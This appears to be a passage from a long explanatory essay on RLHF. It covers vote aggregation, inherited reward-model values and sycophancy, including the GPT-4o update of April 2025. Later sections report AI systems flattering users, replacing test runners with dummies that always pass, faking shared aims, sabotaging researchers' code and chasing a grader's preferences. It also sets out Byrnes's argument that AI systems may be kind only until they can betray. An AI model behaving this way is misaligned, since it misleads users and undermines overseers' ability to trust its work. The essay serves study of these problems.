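A chatbot can fail to represent the raters accurately even when its reward model does. Suppose there are only two answers and 60% of raters prefer A, so the reward model scores A 0.41 points higher. How often the finished model answers A can then be calculated from the formula for perfect training.

| Penalty weight | Starting model gives A 50% of the time | Starting model gives A 10% of the time |
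|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a penalty weight of 1 makes its answers split exactly as the raters did. At a weight of 0.1, the same model gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time, even though the raters' split hasn't changed. In this case, lowering the weight has the same effect as lowering the temperature of the chess networks that imitated human players.

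Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's answer almost disappears. The right-hand column shows a different distortion, which they also trace to the penalty. If the starting model rarely gives answer A, a weight of 1 leaves A far less common than raters would like, so no single weight preserves the split for every question. Real training only approximates the formula, so these percentages indicate the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

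Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the standard penalty with one that makes the model give each answer as often as raters choose it. This would suit questions of taste. But if 10% of raters choose the wrong answer to a factual question, a model that matched them would be wrong 10% of the time.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much satisfaction a chatbot's users could lose this way in the worst case. It assumes that each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in satisfaction multiplied by a number η. The higher η is, the more reliably people choose the answer that satisfies them more. A method's distortion is the best possible average satisfaction divided by the average the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means that average satisfaction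 is a fifth of what it could have been.

Distortion arises because votes understate differences in how strongly people feel. When η is 5, someone whose satisfaction with two options differs by 0.2 picks their favourite 73% of the time, and someone with the largest possible difference, 1, picks it 99% of the time. The second person cares five times as much, but their percentage is only about twice as far above 50%.

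For large values of η, a reward model followed by optimization with no penalty has a worst-case distortion between about η and some multiple of η². No method that collects one comparison from each rater can guarantee a distortion below about η ÷ 2. So when people choose sharply, RLHF's worst case is at least twice as bad as the best method's, which is itself poor. These bounds describe worst cases with specially chosen preferences and don't measure how much satisfaction users of an ordinary chatbot lose.

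### What raters can't say when they must pick one

A rater who has to pick a winner can't say that both answers are fine. To examine how much this might leave out, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let participants in Malaysia approve as many answers as they liked. The right answer there can depend on a person's background. For example, the country's independence can mean Malaya's independence in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia, with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, in 1963.

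The final sample had 20 participants and 107 prompts on matters such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged three AI-written answers to each prompt, giving 321 "preference events", each being one person's verdicts on the three answers. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers won approval from two or more of the three participants, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one majority-approved answer. The answer labelled C was the single winner for only 14 prompts but had majority approval for 73.

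Participants approved 65% of all the answers. If they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers, which is close to the observed 79%. The study shows that people often accept several answers to the same question. It is much weaker evidence that distinct cultural viewpoints explain the pattern, although some of the participants' written reasons are consistent with this.

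Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A trained reward model would score a popular runner-up only slightly below the winner instead of discarding it. The runner-up would mostly disappear later, when training with a low penalty weight made the language model give the winning answer almost every time.

### Values that come from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it is influenced by the judgments of the people who wrote the text that model learned from, as well as those of raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models that anyone can download, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models.

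In earlier work, some of the same researchers had used reward models to score every word or word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained a Llama-based reward model and a Gemma-based one on the same comparisons, but the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love".

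To test this more systematically, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from a dictionary psychologists use to study two broad kinds of values. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friends". When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers describe as a medium effect.

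The contrast was less sharp than "Freedom" and "Love" suggest. Both groups favoured communion words over agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, though the Llama-based models did so less. Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. On a second dictionary, of moral words, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher as answers about the best thing, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The results for the worst thing were less consistent.

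Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the base models gave to these words before any post-training. They also compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma chat models of different sizes. In every pair, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

The ten reward models differed in other ways too, so the researchers trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Since both reward models had learned from the same raters' choices, the remaining gap came from the original Llama and Gemma models.

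The researchers then used a second collection of comparisons, varying the amount of data from 13,000 comparisons to 106,000. More data shrank the gap, but countering the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That was not enough for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma. Two reward models from another team, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, so it may also preserve the base model's leanings.

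One-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation, though the earlier work found similar patterns in answers several words long. Christian and colleagues didn't train chatbots on these reward models, so the effect on finished chatbots is an inference. But the controlled training runs are good evidence that a reward model combines its raters' preferences with leanings that nobody asked the raters about. The base model can then influence the chatbot both through the reward model's scores and through the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.

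### Other ways to combine preferences

Social choice theory, which Altman and Tennenholtz applied to PageRank, offers many alternatives to Borda's rule. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose among them openly instead of adopting a rule by accident. They give an example in which three rules produce three different winners. Of 23 voters, 4 rank the options ABC, 4 rank them ACB, 9 rank them BCA, 4 rank them CAB and 2 rank them CBA. C wins by Borda's rule. A wins by instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. B wins by ranked pairs, which follows the majority on each pair but drops the narrowest result when the majorities contradict one another.

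The theory doesn't determine which rule they should use. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining people's rankings of three or more options that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions must let one person dictate the outcome. One condition is that the group's ranking of A and B must not depend on what people think of C. Borda's rule violated this condition in the example.

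Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions they had tested. Out of the answers that the reward model can put first, it chooses the one that beats the most others by majority vote. It fills each later place the same way and never overturns a unanimous preference. But it ignores the size of each majority, and it requires knowing which answer the majority prefers in every pair, while developers usually have only a few comparisons from each rater.

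Another approach gives up the single score. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can fit this cycle. A reward model fits it best by giving all three answers the same score, as if raters were evenly split on every pair. Dong and colleagues found that reward models with more detailed representations of the answers encounter more of these cycles, so their overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

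A maximal lottery handles the circle by choosing at random, giving each answer a third of the time. In general, it sets the probabilities so that no other way of answering would beat it in a majority vote, on average. Developers can approximate a maximal lottery by training a model to write answers that raters prefer to those of its earlier versions. Gölz and colleagues showed that, for large η, no method using one comparison per rater has a lower worst-case distortion than this one.

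However, maximal lotteries do not generally preserve disagreement. When one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it. In the example with the 60% majority, it would always pick answer A, so the other 40% of raters would get their last choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the scores but had the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, to show where raters disagree. They tested this on a public collection of comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the model's training data didn't include which criterion each rater had used. The model attributed much more of the variation in scores to hidden differences when trained on both groups' comparisons than on either group's alone.

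They then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, and the cautious version did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless questions fell from 68% to 66%. That is a small loss for the added safety, but this method can penalize any answer that divides people. Advice about Pell Grants might look risky only because a minority values it much more than everyone else does.

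Developers can also train several reward models whose choices, taken together, split in the same proportions as the raters' choices, then use one model at random for each answer. This preserves disagreement, but it gives people different answers to the same question for no reason they can see.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should instead learn what each user wants, as GroupLens did for news articles. She cites results in which personalized models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones on a standard set of tasks. Personalization requires data about each user, and Gârbacea acknowledges that it could trap people in filter bubbles, keep their values from changing or make them easier to manipulate. She proposes limiting personalization with safety rules that apply to everyone. Setting those rules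 would still require a way to settle disagreements, because whether a model helps with a dangerous request also affects people other than the user.

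## 2022 to 2026: models trained to win raters' approval

A voting rule can settle disagreements between raters, but it can't remove a preference that most of them share. Many raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user. Hurried raters also approve flawed answers that are long or assertive, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained on upvotes from the question site Stack Exchange learned to write longer and worse answers. Researchers have studied the preference for agreement most closely, and they call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice.

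### How a slight lean becomes a habit

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 55% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 points higher. If the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time, perfect training with a penalty weight of 1 raises that to 34%. A weight of 0.1 raises it to 76%, and 0.05 raises it to 96%.

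Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. Sycophancy rises if the reward model boosts agreeing answers more than correcting ones, and falls if it does the reverse. The size of the change also depends on how evenly the starting model is split between the two kinds of answer. If it agreed with a false belief only 1% of the time, a weight of 0.1 would raise that to 7%.

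Raters can also prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons even though those answers score lower on average. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth because it is absurd. Agreeing answers then score 0.28 points lower on average, so gentle training makes the model agree less. Strong training may not, because it concentrates on the few agreeing answers with the highest scores.

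Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with users. They used factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a language model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a language model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

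### When a higher score means a worse answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimize answers against a reward model before quality suffers. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

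The simplest form of optimization is best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's flaws outweigh that benefit. The table shows an example with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

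| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The small reward model's score rises throughout the table, so a developer who watched only that score would never see the peak. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for values up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

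Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so the penalty only had the same effect as stopping early. The regressional variant of Goodhart's law alone can't explain the fall in gold scores, because random noise would make answers improve less than their scores suggested but wouldn't make them worse.

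These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model and added the amount of comparison data to the law. The revised law fitted their results very closely. But a gold model trained on raters' choices shares the raters' weaknesses, so if they like flattery, flattery counts as quality in both sets of curves.

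### Flattery against correction

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All of them praised a text more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, the assistants often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

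To test whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user against bare corrections and against corrections that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it did the reverse 45% of the time. Paid raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

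The test was severe because each flattering answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the raters couldn't look anything up. But they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so a correction wouldn't have hurt their pride.

Optimizing for a reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased praise and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, sycophancy fell on two of their three measures.

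Older research on sycophancy often failed to separate it from agreeing with someone who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer supported them. In three large collections of human comparisons, most pairs of answers were either equally agreeable or showed only a slight preference for the more agreeable answer. On Chatbot Arena, a public voting site later renamed LMArena, the preferred answer was more agreeable 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time. The gap was about 9 points there, 11 in Anthropic's collection and less than 2 in Community Alignment, which was designed to record diverse values in five countries.

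Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap in favor of agreement widened to 23 points on Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred disagreement. The two datasets differ in their questions, answers and raters, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, but it makes it hard to argue that people simply prefer flattery.

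### When raters can't check the answer

If raters can't tell whether an answer is right, training may improve how right it looks. Wen and colleagues tested this with two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers were hired to judge each answer in 3 minutes. In the other, the model wrote computer programs, and 10 students with programming experience were hired to judge each one in 10 minutes.

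RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

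After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers about stories. Its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

The experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the ICLR machine learning conference, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories. The model being trained therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to be persuasive. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

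Fluri and colleagues reran the story task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the original study's warning sign of accuracy falling as reward rose. It was also absent when they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, which suggests the original result was fragile. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with people.

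The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full stories either, but Fluri and colleagues point out that those judges had other help. The table is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers try to give both the model and the judge enough information. It is better evidence about what training does when nobody can check the answers, which could become common as models take on work their raters don't understand.

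### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

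The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, but they haven't been shown to be the only cause.

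Unlike paid ratings, thumbs-up data come from the person whose opinion the answer supports or challenges. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that such feedback produces more sycophancy, because someone who believes a falsehood will tend to reward an answer that repeats it.

The new version did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI sided with the users and released it. The trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up clicks, which had also helped to train it.

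By Sunday, April 27, the fault was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

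### What flattery does to people

The flattery in April 2025 was obvious enough for users to complain. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied a less obvious kind, in which a model takes the user's side in everyday matters. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In one case, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

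According to the article, the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. The figures only make sense if this means 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The average of the two gaps, weighted by the number of questions, is 49 points. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature.

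Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, 1,605 people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticized them.

| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
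| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

The percentages compare average ratings on a seven-point scale after supportive and critical replies. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. People also trusted the supportive model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again, and some called it objective. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

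The study had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. It therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them reconsider. Either way, people preferred the model that left them less willing to apologize, which makes it awkward for a company to choose which of the two to release.

### A public vote and its candidates

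On LMArena, companies as well as models adapt to what voters like. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have reason to seek one.

Visitors rarely check facts. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data and so competes with free public votes, examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward confident tone and attractive formatting over accuracy. LMArena had already introduced a correction called style control in 2024, which includes length and formatting in the formula so that models get less credit for wins their style can explain. The correction covers only features that a program can count, such as bullet points, so a flattering tone is harder to correct for.

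In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the ranking site, which puzzled people who had tried it. The site had hosted a variant "optimized for conversationality" rather than the version Meta released, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. When Surge AI asked this variant what time it was, it replied with several bulleted options, with bold text and emojis.

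*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score gets a higher score through luck alone. If the scores of 27 equally good models are typically off by 10 points in either direction, the top score will be about 20 points too high.

Frequent testing on LMArena also gives companies more of the voters' questions to train on. Google and OpenAI had together received about 40% of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. When the researchers increased the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models and had complained about its treatment,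 but much of their evidence comes from public records of the votes.

LMArena disputed some of the claims, replying that it publishes scores only for models that companies release, and that any developer may test several variants. Willison objected that a company can still pick its highest scorer for release. LMArena answered that fresh votes quickly remove this advantage. It promised to show which models it had retired, and to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. New votes correct for luck but not for tuning a model to voters' tastes, because the new voters have the same tastes.

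### Remedies

A simple but partial remedy is to add a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scores. When Sharma and colleagues did this, the reward model selected less sycophantic answers, but a perfect judge of truth did far better. In a test on the hardest misconceptions, a model instructed to be sycophantic generated 4,096 answers. The ordinary reward model still chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, and the perfect judge did so about 25% of the time.

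Developers can also subtract points from responses that agree with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. They haven't trained a model this way, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty worked. Such a penalty requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, and a model under strong optimization may learn to agree in ways that the program misses.

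Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't automatically prevent inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead an AI judge to reward agreement. They trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with judges told to emphasize these values, and again with judges told to play them down. Emphasizing the values produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others, so the result depends on what developers ask the judge to value.

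In the same study's tests of 14 models, the largest effect arose after training, from putting a profile of the user just before a question. This raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, which is a drawback of the personalization that Gârbacea recommends as a way to respect people's differences. Even an earlier conversation with a different person raised inappropriate agreement, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. A developer may therefore be able to reduce sycophancy without retraining a model, by controlling which personal details it sees.

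### Bad measurement or bad inheritance?

One reply is that people do value honesty but developers have measured their values badly, because a thumbs-up records a moment's pleasure and a vote between two answers records a quick impression. Several results support this. Paid raters mostly chose corrections that included an explanation. Raters in Community Alignment didn't favour agreement with invalid moral claims. Fluri and colleagues got a more accurate model by letting the model and its judge read the story.

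But better measurement can't remove a preference that people really have. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of raters' preferences rather than a failure of the reward model, which may predict those preferences correctly. Cheng and colleagues' participants had time to talk through conflicts they knew well and still rated the supportive chatbot more highly. Like the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' account of feeds, a person can enjoy being agreed with but, on reflection, want an adviser who will disagree.

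The measurement reply is therefore right about factual errors that a rater would reject with more time or information. It is weaker for personal advice, where developers have to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences to train on. OpenAI faced a version of this choice in April 2025, when users liked the update and a few expert testers had doubts. Both groups gave human judgments, and OpenAI later regretted following the larger group. Cheng and colleagues recorded people's reactions to the advice immediately. Asking the same people a month later, when they knew how the quarrel had turned out, would be a better test of whether they were glad of the advice.

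## 2024 to 2026: training that goes beyond human examples

Raters who can't check an answer may reward one that only looks right. For some tasks, though, a program can check the answer, by comparing a number with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running code against tests. From 2024, developers trained models heavily on such tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 among the systems that made the method central.

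### Learning from checked attempts

The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a model writes eight solutions and two pass, so the average score is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each score, which gives each passing solution +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Training then raises the probability of every word in the passing solutions and lowers the probability of every word in the failing ones.

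In this kind of training, nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of one such project, the model is now limited by "what the reward can recognize as good" rather than by a demonstrator. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much the same way, but it started from random moves, whereas a language model starts from human writing.

The starting point matters because training can only reinforce what the model already does sometimes. If all eight solutions fail, they all have the average score, so the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.006%.

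*What Broke & Why* describes a project in which training raised a model's first-attempt accuracy by about two percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three points. The model had become better at choosing its best approach but had lost some of the others.

That was one project at a modest scale, but small gains can build on one another. Once a model reliably solves easier problems, it begins to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can reinforce those successes. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, for which it had no written solutions to copy.

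### Does niceness come from imitation?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks language models have mostly behaved well because they imitate people, and that this protection weakens as training relies more on reinforcement learning. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he asks why a model's output is ever competent, since random output almost never is. For current models, he says, 99% of the explanation is that a person would have written something similar.

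He illustrates this with numbers he admits are made up, for a difficult proof. An untrained network would produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict text raises that to 0.1%, training on feedback to 1%, and training on checked tasks to 30%. By these figures, text prediction accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95%. But a user would notice the last step most, because the proof goes from almost never appearing to appearing nearly a third of the time.

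Byrnes contrasts imitation with learning from rewards. Seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream teaches you that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if you already want some, but it gives you no reason to want what Ahmed wants. Most people also feel some pull to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. A text predictor imitates people without such drives, because its predictions of what people would write become its output. A system that learns only from rewards neither has these drives nor imitates people, so Byrnes expects it to treat people as objects to be used.

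He then divides a model's possible behaviour into lasting kindness, false kindness that turns to betrayal when an opportunity arises, and behaviour that is plainly bad or incoherent. Human writing contains far more lasting kindness than false kindness. RLHF removes most of the plainly bad behaviour, but raters can't tell lasting kindness from false, so the ratio between them stays the same. Checked tasks reward success by any means, which Byrnes expects to favour the ruthless, falsely kind sort. He suggests that developers may be gaining competence at an "exchange rate", with the ratio worsening as competence rises, and he doesn't know whether better training could prevent this entirely.

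One reply is that the starting model still influences which successful behaviours training produces. Under the formula for perfect training, answers with equal scores keep the same relative probabilities they had in the starting model. For example, if a model can pass a test only by solving the problem or by exploiting a fault in the checking program, the ratio between those two behaviours stays the same after training.

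| Task | Honest success before training | Successful cheating before training | Cheating as a share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30% | 3% | 9% |
| Very hard | 0.1% | 3% | 97% |

On the moderate task, a strongly trained model succeeds nearly every time and is honest in 91% of cases, so it keeps its original leaning. On the very hard task, a model that starts with the same leaning ends up nearly always cheating. The reply therefore works best where honest success is common and the checker is hard to fool.

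Readers raised a related objection to Byrnes's later essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. A model that starts by imitating people might become much better at pursuing goals while keeping human-like ones. Humans invented writing and science without all becoming ruthless, so a model that imitates whatever process people use to invent things might do the same.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of models work in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Some process has to determine which of their new ideas to keep. He argues that it must select them by their results, and that the influence of the original human text would fade with each century. He also thinks that models are much better at imitating a person before and after a month of study than at imitating the learning in between.

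The thought experiment concerns systems far beyond present ones. Byrnes expected language models either to stay close to human knowledge or to need much more selection for results. Models that solve open problems make the second possibility more pressing. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that developers need not build systems whose long-term goals would be safe under extreme optimization, especially at the intermediate levels of ability that matter most for using AI in safety research. A somewhat alien motive is less dangerous in a system that doesn't pursue it across the whole world.

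### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by altering the tests that a program is supposed to pass. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through invented documents or instructions, and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training.

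The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage work, including the study's own code. Anthropic called this broader misconduct an unintended consequence of learning to cheat. Ordinary safety training on chat-like questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

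The researchers found three ways to limit the effect. They could prevent the cheating, use a wider variety of situations in safety training, or tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third method, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but no longer became broadly misaligned. This result fits the character explanation of emergent misalignment.

Later work suggests that the wider effect does not always occur. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks with exploitable scoring. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, they didn't tell the models how to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. It also replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

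Both models also cheated on some new tasks. But on six tests of wider misconduct from the Anthropic study, their scores barely changed with training, and nearly all stayed at about zero. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to produce wider misconduct by telling a model that cheating was terrible while continuing to reward it, but this also failed. Both models did become broadly misaligned when trained directly on bad examples, so they were capable of it.

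Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. The invented documents in the Anthropic study may have taught its model to treat cheating as a single trait that goes with malice. If so, human ideas about cheaters helped to spread the misconduct. But Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too focused on software. A reproduction by the UK AI Security Institute fell between the two results, finding consistent cheating but inconsistent wider effects.

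### Learning what the grader wants

Training on tasks scored by a program may also teach a model to optimize for whatever it predicts the program will reward. In one case, a model answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, after a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this tendency at several points during a training run for OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They made two copies of each version of the model. One copy read invented documents stating that the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The second copy read documents with those preferences swapped. For example, if the first copy used the grader's preferred style in 80% of its programs and the second used that same style in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in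 the grader's favour.

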